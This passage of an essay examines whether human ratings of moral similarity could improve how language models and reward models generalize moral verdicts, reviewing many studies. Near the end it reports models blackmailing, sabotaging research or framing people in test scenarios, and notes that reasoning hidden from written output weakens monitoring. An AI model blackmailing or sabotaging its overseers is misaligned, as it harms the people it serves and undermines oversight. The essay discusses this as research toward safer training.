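| Human ratings | Text length | 70.2 | 72 | 48.3 | 476 |
| Text length | Text length | 80.4 | 31 | 44.3 | 531 |

Human similarities were far better for learning morality, as expected. The length-based kernel should have been ideal for predicting the length of new descriptions, but it did slightly worse than human ratings. Wynn and colleagues attribute this to a few runs with an unlucky split of the acts.

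The 594 bad acts are even harder to explain. If K can be inverted, the agent's prediction for any act it has tried is exactly the verdict it received, whatever the similarities are. (In the robot example, 1 × −1.875 + .2 × −0.625 gives −2, the known verdict on stealing a wallet.) With only 25 acts and 1,000 steps, even an agent with useless similarities should soon have learned which acts to avoid. Perhaps the program smoothed its predictions heavily, or K couldn't be inverted because some descriptions were equally long. In either case, the agent's failure doesn't show how useless text length is for learning morality.

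A more worrying possibility is that the agent relied on wording rather than moral similarity. Of the 50 descriptions, 23 begin with "Demand" or "Refuse", and many of these describe something unreasonable, such as demanding a private jet from the neighbours. Most of the pleasant acts, such as going to a concert, begin with other words. An agent could avoid many bad acts by noticing the first word, and both people and language models may have rated acts as similar partly because they began with the same word. A kernel based on shared words would have been a better control than one based on length.

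### Limits of the experiment

The paper presents the task as a simulation of an assistant that adapts to one user, but the agents learned average verdicts and were compared with average similarities, not any individual's. If people differ in what they find similar, as Verheyen and Peterson's students seem to have done, the average could mislead an agent about a particular user. The feedback was also unrealistically consistent. Each verdict differed from the average by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1 point out of 100, whereas real people often change their answers when asked again.

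Another problem is the effort needed to collect similarity ratings. Wynn and colleagues collected about 28,000 of them but only 1,000 moral verdicts, 20 for each of 50 acts. To teach an agent about these acts alone, asking people for all the verdicts directly would have taken a small fraction of the effort. Human similarity ratings are worth collecting only if they can be reused for many values or users, or if a model can learn from them to judge the similarity of acts that nobody has rated.

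Modern chatbots may not need human-like similarities to judge simple acts. In a further experiment, nine language models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3, read the past verdicts as text and chose the acts themselves. All nine averaged fewer than three immoral choices per run, and most averaged less than one. Models whose similarities were closer to people's still tended to make fewer immoral choices, but the correlation was only −.16. GPT-4 made few immoral choices even though its similarities had correlated at only .40 with people's. It had presumably learned in training that stealing is wrong and didn't have to work it out from feedback.

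This fits a general point about people and machines in *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023). Two systems can produce the same outputs from different representations, so representational alignment is neither necessary nor sufficient for aligned behaviour. The paper still considers it a useful tool, because a system's initial representations limit what it learns. Human-like similarities should therefore matter most for acts on which a model doesn't already have a verdict, and the 50 acts from ETHICS include few of those.

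### Changing the similarities inside a model

Wynn and colleagues kept each agent's similarities fixed, but Li, Teng and colleagues (2026) changed them in *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models*. They started from the idea that people organize a moral concept around central cases and regard other cases as more or less typical of it, much as Peterson does with paradigm cases. Across 23 language models, they found that the models' internal representations often failed to separate opposite moral categories or to reflect how typical a case was. Larger models and models with more alignment training had the same problem.

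They then trained models on 251,334 human moral annotations in two ways. Training the models' answers taught the models the intended judgments but left their representations largely unchanged. It also made the models more vulnerable to adversarial prompts, which disguise a harmful request. Training the representations directly, without supervising any answers, improved explicit judgments less but made the models consistently more robust to such prompts. This would make sense if resisting a disguised request depends on recognizing that it resembles an ordinary harmful one.

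The evidence that human-like similarities can make an AI system safer is better here than in the experiment with 50 acts, because Li and colleagues compared two uses of the same data. However, they took their target from people's moral judgments of cases, not from similarity ratings. Their results support making a model's representations more human-like, but they don't show that this requires asking people how similar two cases are.

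It also matters where in a model we measure similarity. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, trained four open language models on one value at a time and measured how this changed their behaviour on 66 values from Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. The similarity between embeddings of two values' descriptions correlated at only .05 with how far training on one value carried over to the other. When they instead compared a model's internal activity as it applied the values, the correlation was as high as .45. The same embedding model was one of the 20 that supplied similarities to Wynn and colleagues' agents. Those agents had to use the similarities they were given, whereas a trained network generalizes according to its own similarities, which embeddings of descriptions may not capture. Liu and colleagues didn't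 compare the networks' similarities with people's.

Language models can also generalize by similarities that most users would consider irrelevant. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models by giving them examples of a user's choices in which a value always went together with a superficial feature. For instance, the user might always prefer a formal assistant that avoids harm to an informal one that is fair. The models then had to predict whether this user would choose an informal assistant that avoids harm or a formal one that is fair. Their predictions followed the value only 30 percent of the time, and less than half the time even when they were explicitly told to follow it.

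The models gave more weight to formality than to harm when they judged which new option was most like the old ones. This wasn't a logical mistake, because the user's choices fit both interpretations equally well. People's similarity judgments could show whether they would also give more weight to formality. As of late 2026, nobody seems to have trained a language model on ratings of moral similarity and then tested it this way.

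## Whether language models can supply the ratings

Training a language model on moral similarity would probably take far more ratings than anyone has collected. Wynn and colleagues used 50 acts, which made 1,225 pairs and took about 28,000 ratings. A thousand acts would make 499,500 pairs. With the same 23 ratings per pair and 140 pairs per person, rating them all would take about 82,000 people. Having a language model rate the pairs would cost very little by comparison.

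To supply ratings for a map of average human judgments, a language model needs to reproduce people's average ratings. Reproducing the disagreement among people is harder, but the model must also do this if the ratings are used to find out whether people share that map.

### Similarity between ordinary concepts

Moullec and Douven (2024), in *Cheaper Spaces*, propose replacing similarity ratings with ready-made semantic vector spaces (collections of embeddings). Others had trained neural networks on human ratings to predict where new items belong on a map. Moullec and Douven object that this is still expensive and that the networks don't generalize far beyond their training items. They conclude that some ready-made spaces approximate human similarity judgments quickly and cheaply, but a researcher still needs human ratings to find out which ones do. They list moral values among the things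 for which others have drawn spaces, along with colours and pain, but their conclusion is about similarity in general and may not hold for moral cases.

Language models can do well on everyday words. In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3 70B descriptions of concepts and measured how similar two concepts were by comparing the model's internal activity as it was about to name each one. These similarities correlated at .78 with people's ratings of word pairs, compared with .46 for FastText, an older set of word embeddings. On odd-one-out questions about objects, the model picked the same object as people 52 percent of the time, against 33 percent for guessing.

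Embedding models did less well in another test. Li, Groos and Bent (2026), in *Aligned Machine*, asked 115 people which of two pairs of items was more similar. On pairs of words, seven text embedding models agreed with people 57 to 69 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50 percent. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large did best. But people often disagreed with each other. On the comparisons that 11 or more people judged, the majority answer got at most about 72 percent of the votes on average, so even a model that always predicted the majority answer would often disagree with individual people.

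Neither test used moral cases, which are likely to be harder because changing one word of a description can turn a good deed into a bad one.

### When one word changes the verdict

Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, tested this with verdicts in August 2025. They took 30 moral scenarios from earlier research and reworded each one slightly so that its meaning changed. In one, a person cuts off an elder's beard to shame him, and in the new version to shave him. Of 374 Americans, some rated the original scenarios from −4 (extremely unethical) to 4 (extremely ethical) and the others rated the reworded ones. Four language models rated both sets:

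| | Correlation with people, original | Correlation with people, reworded | Average change in rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | | | 2.20 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | .97 | .46 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o-mini | .99 | .53 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | .99 | .64 | 1.18 |
| Centaur | .99 | .61 | 1.25 |

Centaur is a version of Llama trained on about 10 million human responses from psychology experiments, but this training hardly helped here. The clearest failures came from GPT-4o-mini. For example, people approved of a campaign to release wrongfully convicted prisoners (2.60) and disapproved of one to release *rightfully* convicted prisoners (−1.35), but GPT-4o-mini gave the two campaigns almost the same rating (3.86 and 3.81).

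The high correlations for the original scenarios show only that the models could tell good acts from bad ones. People rated 16 of these acts as clearly good and 14 as clearly bad, with nothing in between. If a program had given every good act one score and every bad act another, its scores would also have correlated at .99 with people's ratings. A map also has to show which bad acts are alike.

In a study published in *Scientific Reports*, Matthew Grizzard's team compared the average ratings of 940 people for 60 situations with predictions from two OpenAI models, text-davinci-003 and GPT-4o (Ohio State University, *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment*, 2026). The predictions correlated highly with people's ratings but differed clearly from them in 52 of the 60 situations. The models tended to rate good and neutral acts as better than people did, and bad acts as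 worse. One model used only 9 different scores and the other used 16, while the human averages took 57 different values. With 9 scores, at least 171 of the 1,770 pairs of situations must be tied. If we estimated similarity from ratings like these, we would have to treat the two situations in each tied pair as equally wrong, even though people distinguish nearly all such pairs.

In June 2026, Dillion, Liu and colleagues replied to the rewording study in *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments*. They object that many of that study's reworded scenarios made no sense, such as one about rescuing a tree from an injured kitten, so we can't learn much from a model's failure to match people's ratings of them. They had 727 Americans rate 72 original scenarios and 72 new versions that varied how much help or harm an act caused, how vulnerable the victim was and whether the act was intentional. The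 models, which included GPT-5-chat and Qwen-3-32B, matched people's ratings better on scenarios that people said they found less confusing.

This objection is fair for the kitten but not for the prisoners, since anyone can understand a campaign to free guilty people. A better reason to doubt that the problem persists is that the four models were already dated. None of the studies in this section tested a model released in 2026, and better models learn to notice details like the word "rightfully". Nobody seems to have run this kind of check on similarity ratings, even with the older models. Researchers could take two cases that people find alike, change one decisive fact in one of them, and see whether the model's similarity rating falls as much as people's ratings do.

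### Similar verdicts, different motives

A model can agree with people about how good an act is and still see it as a different kind of act. Wu and Dreher (2026), in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, found this in September 2026 with a story about a doctor who discovers fraudulent billing. The doctor either stays silent or reports it to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. In an earlier experiment, people had rated the doctor's moral character and four possible motives on six-point scales. Wu and Dreher gave the same task to five models. The table shows how much the average ratings rose when the doctor reported the fraud instead of staying silent, for the smaller of two human samples (125 people) and the matching model runs:

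| | People | GPT-4o | gpt-oss-120b | Gemini 2.5 Pro | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral character | +1.23 | +2.27 | +2.61 | +2.21 | +1.12 | +0.62 |
| Duty | +2.55 | +3.62 | +3.93 | +4.95 | +1.74 | +0.62 |
| Helping others | −0.01 | +2.60 | +3.52 | +2.15 | +1.74 | +0.65 |
| Self-interest | −0.80 | −0.73 | −3.07 | −2.76 | −1.06 | −0.31 |
| Hostility | +0.66 | −0.15 | −0.38 | +0.49 | −0.20 | +0.26 |

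The models' average character ratings for the four versions of the story correlated at .90 to .95 with people's, though four averages are very few for a correlation. People rated a doctor who reported the fraud as no keener to help others than one who stayed silent, and as somewhat more hostile towards colleagues. But all five models rated the doctor who reported it as keener to help, and three rated that doctor as less hostile.

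These differences could affect similarity judgments. Someone who suspects that a whistleblower is settling a score may find the case similar to one where an employee spreads a true but damaging story about a rival. A model that attributes only altruism to the whistleblower would probably compare the case to other good deeds. This is a guess, because Wu and Dreher didn't ask about similarity. But people and models could agree on verdicts and still judge similarity differently, as in the imaginary villages of Ash and Cedar, which had identical verdicts but different maps.

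### Moral categories inside models

Researchers can look for moral structure in a model's internal activity instead of asking it for ratings. Yu, Yi and colleagues did this in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (January 2026) for 14 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Seven were base models, trained only to predict text, and the other seven were versions of these trained further to follow instructions.

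The researchers used about 200 short scenarios for each of five moral foundations and another 200 about social norms. For each foundation, they averaged the model's activity over its scenarios and subtracted the average for a comparison group:

v = mean activity for the foundation − mean activity for the comparison group

The result, v, is a direction in the space of the model's possible internal states. To test it, the researchers had the model read Reddit posts that people had labelled by moral foundation, and measured how far its internal activity for each post lay along v. If v captures care, for example, posts about care should score higher than posts in the comparison group.

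The directions separated posts about each foundation from comparison posts, but only slightly. The seven base models separated authority best and loyalty worst. In the median model, a random post about authority scored higher than a random comparison post 61 percent of the time, compared with 56 percent for loyalty and 50 percent by chance. Yu and colleagues also measured each foundation at whichever layer of the network separated it best, which makes the separation look somewhat larger than it is. Still, the directions affect the models' behavior. When the researchers pushed a model's activity along a direction, its answers to a questionnaire about that foundation shifted roughly in proportion to the push in 68 of 70 tests.

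They then measured how well the models separated each pair of foundations. The distances don't reproduce the theory's division into individualizing and binding foundations. In 12 of the 14 models, purity was far from all the other foundations and fairness was closer to authority than to care. Loyalty and authority nearly coincided in all 14. In the instruction-trained Llama 3.1 8B, for instance, authority was 0.07 standard deviations from loyalty and 0.82 from purity.

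The models' structure partly resembles the tree that Landy and Bartels drew from people's predictions. In both, purity stands apart and fairness is closer to authority than to care. But people put care in the same large category as fairness, loyalty and authority, while most of the models kept it separate. The resemblance is also hard to interpret, because the human tree partly reflects how common each wrong is. Yu and colleagues describe the models' structure as aligned with human judgments, but they tested only whether it separates posts that people had labelled differently and didn't compare it with people's similarity ratings.

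Fairness was also closer to authority than to care in six of the seven base models, so models seem to pick up this pattern from ordinary text rather than from later training. This gives some hope that language models contain usable information about how wrongs relate to each other. But a researcher would want the model to supply ratings of particular cases, and a map of five foundations can't show where a particular case belongs.

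### Reproducing disagreement

Language models reproduce people's average ratings better than their disagreements. Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, collected 1,618 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. In July 2025 they compared the share of commenters who found the behaviour acceptable with the share of a model's answers that did, asking each model as many times as there were human judgments. The GPT models, including GPT-4o-mini and o1, were off by 25 percentage points on average. The models matched people well when nearly everyone agreed, but the gap was about 34 points on the most divisive dilemmas, because the models often gave the same answer almost every time.

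The models also gave a narrower range of reasons. Their ten most common values, led by autonomy and care, made up 82 percent of the values in their explanations, compared with 35 percent for people's ten most common values. If people judge similarity by the considerations they notice, a map based on ratings from a model that uses fewer may lack some of the dimensions in people's judgments.

One remedy is to tell the model whom to imitate. Russo and colleagues gave the GPT models an age and gender to adopt, and the results were slightly worse. Wu and Dreher also gave their models demographic profiles, and an age difference of about 16 years changed the ratings by at most 0.22 points, usually by less than 0.10. They had no data on whether age affected the human ratings, so it isn't clear that this small effect is a failure. In the study by Landy and Bartels, demographics hardly predicted whose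 answers fitted the tree. If the same is true of similarity ratings, demographic profiles won't reproduce people's disagreement, however well a model follows the profiles.

Dillion and colleagues suggest asking the model to estimate what percentage of people would choose each point on the scale, or the standard deviation of their answers, instead of answering as one person. This captured the range of human verdicts better than asking the same question repeatedly. The models were fairly good at predicting how much people would disagree, but poor at predicting how wrong their own estimates were.

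Even perfect percentages for every pair would not be enough for moral maps, however, because they don't show which ratings come from the same person. Half of the students compared the imaginary dam to *Challenger* and the other half compared it to broadband in North Dakota, so half of the ratings for each pair are 7 and half are 1. We would get the same percentages if half of the students rated both pairs 7 and the others rated both pairs 1, because some people give higher ratings than others. The same percentages could therefore reflect either different moral standards or different uses of the scale. Individual differences scaling also requires data on which ratings came from the same person.

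A model might still help if it had a sample of each person's own ratings. Researchers could test this with Verheyen and Peterson's published data, in which each student rated all 45 pairs. They could show a model 30 of a student's ratings and have it predict the other 15. To be useful, the model would have to do better than the group average, which predicts a typical student's ratings poorly.

### The circularity problem

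If a language model rated all 499,500 pairs and researchers trained a second model on those ratings, the second model could learn only the first model's similarity judgments. In the experiment by Wynn and colleagues, GPT-4's similarity ratings correlated at .40 with people's. A second model that copied GPT-4's ratings perfectly would correlate at 1 with its training data but still only at .40 with people's ratings. Collecting more ratings from GPT-4 would reduce random error but not systematic errors, and testing the second model on GPT-4 ratings held out from training would not reveal them.

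There is even less to gain from training a model on its own ratings, because it already gives them. Such training adds no information about people, though it could still bring the model's internal representations closer to its answers, since Li, Teng and colleagues found that training one can leave the other largely unchanged.

Using several models as teachers helps only if they make different mistakes. In the rewording study, the four models' ratings of the reworded scenarios correlated at .71 to .92 with each other but at only .46 to .64 with people's ratings. Averaging the models' ratings would have kept the mistakes they shared, and it would have been wrong to treat their agreement as a sign of accuracy.

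Models can also write the scenarios. Yu and colleagues had GPT-5-mini write roughly nine in ten of theirs, which human experts then reviewed. Reviewers can remove a bad scenario, but they may not notice that a whole kind of case is missing. If a model's scenarios about loyalty cover only a narrow range of cases, they will resemble each other more than scenarios written by people would, and another model may then recognize the category more easily.

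Researchers can test a model's ratings against a sample of human ratings. Schröder and colleagues cite Harding and colleagues' objection that if researchers must check a model against human data anyway, they might as well use the human data. This objection is convincing for a study of 30 scenarios but not for one of half a million pairs. People could rate 1,000 randomly chosen pairs, with 23 ratings for each pair. That would take fewer ratings than Wynn and colleagues collected, and would estimate the correlation between the model's ratings and people's to within about .06.

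That correlation could be misleading in the same way as the .99 for verdicts. Most randomly chosen pairs of moral cases have little in common, so a model could score well just by recognizing unrelated cases. If people find only one pair in a hundred very similar, the sample will contain about ten such pairs, too few to test the judgments that matter most for treating like cases alike. Researchers should add pairs that the model rates as similar and check whether people agree. They could also ask people which cases a given case reminds them of, to find pairs that people consider similar but the model does not.

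## What similarity data could add to preference comparisons

Even if researchers could collect accurate similarity ratings cheaply, the ratings would be worth using in training only if they contained information that preference comparisons don't.

### What a preference comparison leaves open

A company that trains a chatbot typically shows people two answers to the same question and asks which is better. It then trains a reward model, a network that gives each answer a score r, to predict people's choices. The usual formula comes from Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952:

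P(a preferred to b) = exp(r(a)) / [exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b))]

The probability depends only on the gap between the two scores. It is 50 percent for a gap of 0, 88 percent for a gap of 2 and 98 percent for a gap of 4. The political scientists who had people compare 74 wrongs used another form of this formula to estimate how severe each wrong was.

Training adjusts the network to reduce the penalty −log P for the choices people made. If 88 percent of people prefer a, the best gap is 2. If everyone prefers a, a larger gap always lowers the penalty, so the comparisons set no upper limit on the gap.

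Preference comparisons also don't determine the score of an answer that nobody has compared. Suppose a customer asks a shop's chatbot whether a heater is safe. One answer describes a fault in the heater, another denies that there is one, and reviewers prefer the honest answer. Their choice fits equally well with the rule that lying is bad and the rule that technical details are good. The reward model then has to score a third answer, which says that the heater passed a safety test it never had. The score will be low if the model has learned that lying is bad, but it may be high if the model has learned that technical details are good.

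Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) showed in *Model Spec Midtraining* that training examples can fail to determine a model's values. They trained language models on documents about a model spec, a statement of how a model should behave, and then fine-tuned them on examples of aligned behaviour. Two models with identical fine-tuning could end up with different values, depending on the spec in the earlier documents.

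A system that misunderstands how people group things can also infer the wrong values. For example, a shopper might always buy the more expensive of two brands of coffee without knowing that they are the same product. A system that treats them as the same coffee will conclude that the shopper enjoys paying more. Wynn and colleagues cite research suggesting that a system may need an explicit model of people's concepts to infer their values from their behaviour.

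### A direction and a limit

Similarity ratings could restrict how a reward model scores new cases. If like cases deserve like treatment, two similar cases should get similar scores. One way to write this is

|r(a) − r(b)| ≤ L · d(a,b)

Here d is the dissimilarity of the two cases, and L is the largest gap in scores that the designer allows per unit of dissimilarity. This limit, called a Lipschitz condition, is an assumption about how scores should relate to dissimilarity, and the ratings don't prove it.

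In the heater example, suppose people rate similarity from 1 to 7, and we subtract each average rating from 7 to get d. Reviewers' choices have already produced scores of 2 for admitting the fault and −2 for denying it. With L = 1, the possible scores for two other answers are:

| The chatbot | Distance from admitting the fault | Distance from denying the fault | Possible scores |
|---|---|---|---|
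| Claims a safety test that never happened | 5 | 1 | −3 to −1 |
| Gives a customer's address to a caller who claims to be a police officer | 6 | 6 | −4 to 4 |

The false claim about the test must score within 1 point of the denial, so it is at least 3 points below the honest answer. By the Bradley-Terry formula, at least 95 percent of people should prefer the honest answer to the false claim, although nobody has compared the two.

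This prediction needed both kinds of data. The similarity ratings don't show which answers are good, since we could reverse the sign of every score, or set all scores to zero, without breaking any limit. The comparison between admitting and denying the fault shows which is better, and the ratings show how far that result applies to other cases, but only those that resemble a known one. The range for the customer's address is so wide that it hardly helps. A large distance also doesn't mean that the scores must differ, since murder and treason are quite dissimilar but may be equally wrong.

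The limits can also contradict each other if ratings don't behave like distances, as Tversky argued. Suppose people put the false claim 1 unit from the denial and 2 units from the admission. Its score would have to be both between −3 and −1 and between 0 and 4, which is impossible. The conflict arises because the ratings break the triangle inequality: the admission and the denial are 5 units apart, but their distances from the false claim add up to only 3. A designer would have to treat the limits as approximate, for example by penalizing violations instead of ruling them out.

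### When similar cases deserve different verdicts

Two men break into a pharmacy and steal the same medicine. One gives it to his sick child and the other sells it. People might rate these cases 6 out of 7 for similarity, since the act and the pharmacist's loss are the same. That rating puts the cases 1 unit apart. If the theft for resale scores −3, a limit of L = 1 keeps the father's theft between −4 and −2, so the reward model would rate it almost as bad as the theft for resale, or worse.

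Suppose people would give the father a score of 1. The gap between the two thefts would then be 4, so L would have to be at least 4. But with L = 4, the false claim about the heater could score anywhere from −6 to 2, as high as the honest answer. A single pair like this can make the limit almost useless for all the other cases. Penalizing violations rather than forbidding them reduces the problem, because many direct comparisons between the two thefts can outweigh the penalty. The father's score is then most likely to be wrong if nobody has compared his case with anything.

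Such pairs also occur outside philosophers' examples. In the rewording study, Schröder and colleagues asked people about someone who always pays off debts before buying things for themselves. The average rating was 2.56 on the scale from −4 to 4. When the researchers changed "things for themselves" to "food for their children", it fell to −0.32, and the standard deviation rose from 1.46 to 2.34, so people also disagreed more. GPT-4o-mini's rating rose slightly, from 3.7 to 3.81. If a designer estimated similarity from wording, or from a model insensitive to such changes, the limit would extend approval of the first case to the second.

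Asking about moral similarity should help, because people might then rate the similarity of the two thefts 2 out of 7, and the resulting distance of 5 would allow the gap between the verdicts. But they may give this rating only because they already judged one theft to be much worse than the other. If so, the rating mostly repeats their verdicts, and asking for the verdicts would take less work. Similarity ratings add most when people notice a morally relevant feature, such as the motive, that verdicts on the known cases don't reveal.

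Researchers can also learn how context matters from verdicts alone. In *Morality is Contextual*, Freire and Khamassi (2025) asked 101 people whether they would blame, support or be neutral about what someone did in each of 300 scenarios. The scenarios covered six actions that violate rules against killing, deceiving or breaking the law. For each action, a program grouped scenarios that had similar distributions of answers, so it would separate the two thefts if people blamed the dealer more. The resulting system matched most people's judgments about 60 percent of the time, roughly twice as often as a language model that judged the scenarios directly. However, similarity ratings could distinguish between two thefts that people blame equally for different reasons, which this grouping can't do.

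### Ways to use the ratings

The most direct use is to add a term to the reward model's training. People see three cases and pick the two that are most alike. Call one of these the anchor a, the other p, and the remaining case n. The triplet loss is

loss = max( D(a,p) − D(a,n) + m, 0 )

D is the squared distance between two cases in the network's internal representation, and m is the margin by which the similar pair should be closer. Suppose people group the denial of the fault with the false claim about the test and leave out the honest answer. If the denial is 3 units from the false claim and 2 units from the honest answer, the squared distances are 9 and 4, so with m = 1 the loss is 9 − 4 + 1 = 6. Training will move the two lies closer together and the honest answer farther away. Once the distances are, for example, 1 and 4, the loss is zero and this triplet no longer affects training.

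A designer can then train on both kinds of data at once:

total loss = −Σ log P(people's choice) + λ Σ triplet loss

The number λ determines how much the similarity judgments count. If the reward model calculates each score as a weighted sum of the numbers in its representation, a limit like the one above also applies here. The gap between two scores can't exceed the length of the weight vector times the (unsquared) distance between the two representations, so pulling cases together limits how differently the model can score them. But the triplet loss only makes a similar pair closer than the alternatives, so the pair may still be far apart.

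Designers could also leave the training unchanged and use similarity to choose which comparisons to ask for. In the heater example, the false claim has a range of 2 points and the customer's address has a range of 8, so the next question should be about the address. Rough similarity estimates from a language model might be good enough, because a bad estimate would waste a question but wouldn't add false data to the reward model's training.

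The third use is to check a finished model. If a reward model gives the false claim a score of 1 and the denial −2, the gap of 3 exceeds the limit of 1, so a reviewer should look at the pair. The check would also flag the two medicine thefts, but the reviewer could dismiss that pair because the motives justify the gap. A model that gives every answer the same score would pass, so this check can only supplement a test of whether the model predicts people's preferences. Peterson and Gärdenfors' proposed measure of alignment would catch different errors, since it depends on where a machine places cases on people's map.

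Such a check may be increasingly important because it doesn't rely on a model's account of its own reasons. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey expects that reading models' outputs and written reasoning may become a less effective way to catch problems. Someone who wants to know whether a model treats like cases alike can instead compare its decisions.

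### Teaching robots what matters

The closest test of similarity data against preference comparisons comes from robotics. In *SIRL*, Bobu, Liu and colleagues (2023) wanted robots to learn which features of a movement matter to people before learning any one person's preferences. A person may want a robot to carry a mug low over the table one day, so that it won't break if it falls, and high up another day. The height matters on both days, although the preference changes. A preference comparison from the first day may also give no information about the distance to a laptop, because the person didn't care about the laptop that day.

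The researchers used the triplet loss to train a network on people's choices of the two most similar movements out of three. They then used the Bradley-Terry formula to train it on individual preferences. In simulations, they compared this with networks trained instead on the same number of preference comparisons from 1, 10 or 50 simulated people. Each movement of a simulated robot arm consisted of 2,037 numbers, but the simulated people cared about only four features, such as the arm's distance from a laptop.

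With 1,000 similarity answers, the network predicted new preferences better than all the alternatives. With only 100, it did no better than chance on the robot arm, unless the researchers first trained it to reconstruct the movements. Networks that started with preference comparisons often did worse than networks with random, untrained representations. Bobu and colleagues suggest that the networks that started with preference comparisons learned features that happened to fit the early preferences but were misleading for later ones.

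These simulations favored similarity answers because the simulated people judged similarity by exactly the four features that determined their preferences. Real people might also judge how similar two movements are by their shape or speed. Wynn and colleagues' simulated verdicts had the same weakness.

The researchers therefore also recruited ten people, most with a technical background, to watch movements of the simulated arm. Each gave 100 similarity answers and 100 preference comparisons. The representation learned from their similarity answers was about twice as good as a random one for recovering two features, the distances from the table and the laptop. It also led to better predictions of their preferences (p = .025), even when the researchers left a person's similarity answers out of the training (p = .043).

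That last result is encouraging because it means one group's similarity judgments can help a robot learn another person's preferences. But the researchers had told everyone which two features to consider, and they acknowledge that they almost "engineered" what people had in mind. They also compared the method only with a random representation, which used no human data, so we can't tell from this part of the study whether another 1,000 preference comparisons would have helped just as much. Some people found it hard to answer when one feature made two movements similar and the other made them different, and moral cases will often pose the same difficulty.

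### Retraining vision models

Researchers in computer vision have used far more data. In *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments*, Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues (2023) used 4.7 million odd-one-out answers from 12,340 people about photographs of 1,854 objects. They adjusted the representations of existing vision models so that the models would pick the same odd one out as people.

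Doing this in the simplest way made the models worse at other tasks. The table shows the results for one version of CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions:

| | Original model | Fitted to human answers | Fitted to human answers while preserving neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the same odd one out as people | 46.7% | 60.1% | 60.1% |
| Classifies images after five examples per class | 67.7% | 47.6% | 69.9% |

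With the simple method, only 12 percent of images kept the same nearest neighbour, compared with 76 percent when the researchers added a loss term that preserved the original neighbourhoods. The human answers were about random sets of three objects, and objects chosen this way, such as a dog, a truck and a banana, usually differ in obvious ways. A model can match these answers by separating animals from vehicles and food, but it may lose the differences between breeds of dog in the process.

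A reward model could lose moral distinctions in the same way. Most random sets of three moral cases would teach it to separate thefts from lies and acts of kindness, but not a theft for a sick child from a theft for resale. The usual measure of success, how often the model agrees with people about the odd one out, wouldn't reveal this loss, because both versions of the vision model did equally well on it. Anyone who trains a reward model on moral similarity should therefore include sets of closely related cases and test the model on near-identical pairs.

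The benefit seemed to come from the human judgments, because when the researchers used deliberately wrong answers instead, performance either stayed the same or fell substantially. Models trained on images with text improved, but models trained only to classify images gained little or nothing on most tasks, perhaps because they didn't already represent the concepts that people use to compare objects. If the same is true of language models, similarity training can help a model use moral distinctions it already represents but may not give it new ones.

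In *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (November 2025), Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues reduced the number of human answers needed per image. They fitted a teacher model to the same 4.7 million answers, had it judge 10 million new triplets, and trained other vision models on those judgments. On tests where a model sees one example of each class, accuracy improved in 32 of 40 cases. On photographs that vision models tend to misclassify, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points.

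The circularity problem is smaller here than for a language model that rates moral cases without any human training data. The teacher had learned from people, and it matched their answers on 61.7 percent of held-out triplets. Because people disagree with each other, the most it could have matched was 66.7 percent. A moral version would need a teacher that comes similarly close to that limit. Muttenthaler and colleagues think that language models may also lack some of the larger structure of human concepts, but they didn't test this.

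Nobody seems to have run a comparable experiment on a language model's moral judgments. Wynn and colleagues' agents used fixed similarities between 50 acts, and Li, Teng and colleagues changed models' representations using moral judgments of cases rather than similarity ratings. A fair test would train one reward model on preference comparisons alone and another on both comparisons and triplets, with people spending the same number of hours on each dataset. The researchers would then test both models on kinds of cases that neither had seen, and on pairs like the two thefts.

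### Similarity or reasons?

There may be a better way to teach a model how far a verdict should carry over to other cases. Anthropic's researchers tested several methods in *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026). They used fictional scenarios that tempt an AI system to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22 percent of them on average.

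The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts of closely similar scenarios in which the assistant behaved well, but this reduced misbehaviour only to 15 percent. When the assistant in the transcripts also reasoned about its ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3 percent, and with roughly three times as much data, to about 1 percent. Training on conversations in which a user faces a dilemma and the assistant gives advice worked equally well with one twenty-eighth as much data. It also led to better results on a separate, broader audit of the model's behaviour.

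People would surely rate the near-copies of the test as more similar to it than the conversations about users' dilemmas. So if we had used similarity ratings to predict which training would carry over, we would probably have chosen the wrong data. The content of the answers mattered more. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote its advice to fit its constitution, the misbehaviour rate was 19 percent instead of about 1 percent, even though the users' questions were the same.

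In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories about well-behaved AI systems. The blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 percent, even though the stories weren't specifically about blackmail. A story can explain why a character acts well, and a reader can apply that explanation to situations that look quite different.

This is a serious argument against relying on similarity ratings. A rating of 2 for the two thefts shows that people see an important difference, but a rater could explain that difference in seconds by writing "he stole it for his sick child." Researchers could ask raters to add such a sentence to each rating, then train a model on the explanations and use the ratings to test whether it applies them as people do.

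Similarity may still affect how models generalize, however. Kutasov and colleagues didn't measure it, and the advice may have resembled the test in a way that influenced the results, such as by involving a similar conflict between a goal and a rule. They also say that they don't fully understand why some of their methods work. They didn't test whether a model trained on reasons draws moral distinctions where people do, so a model that stops blackmailing people could still treat the father like the dealer.

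### Cost and disagreement

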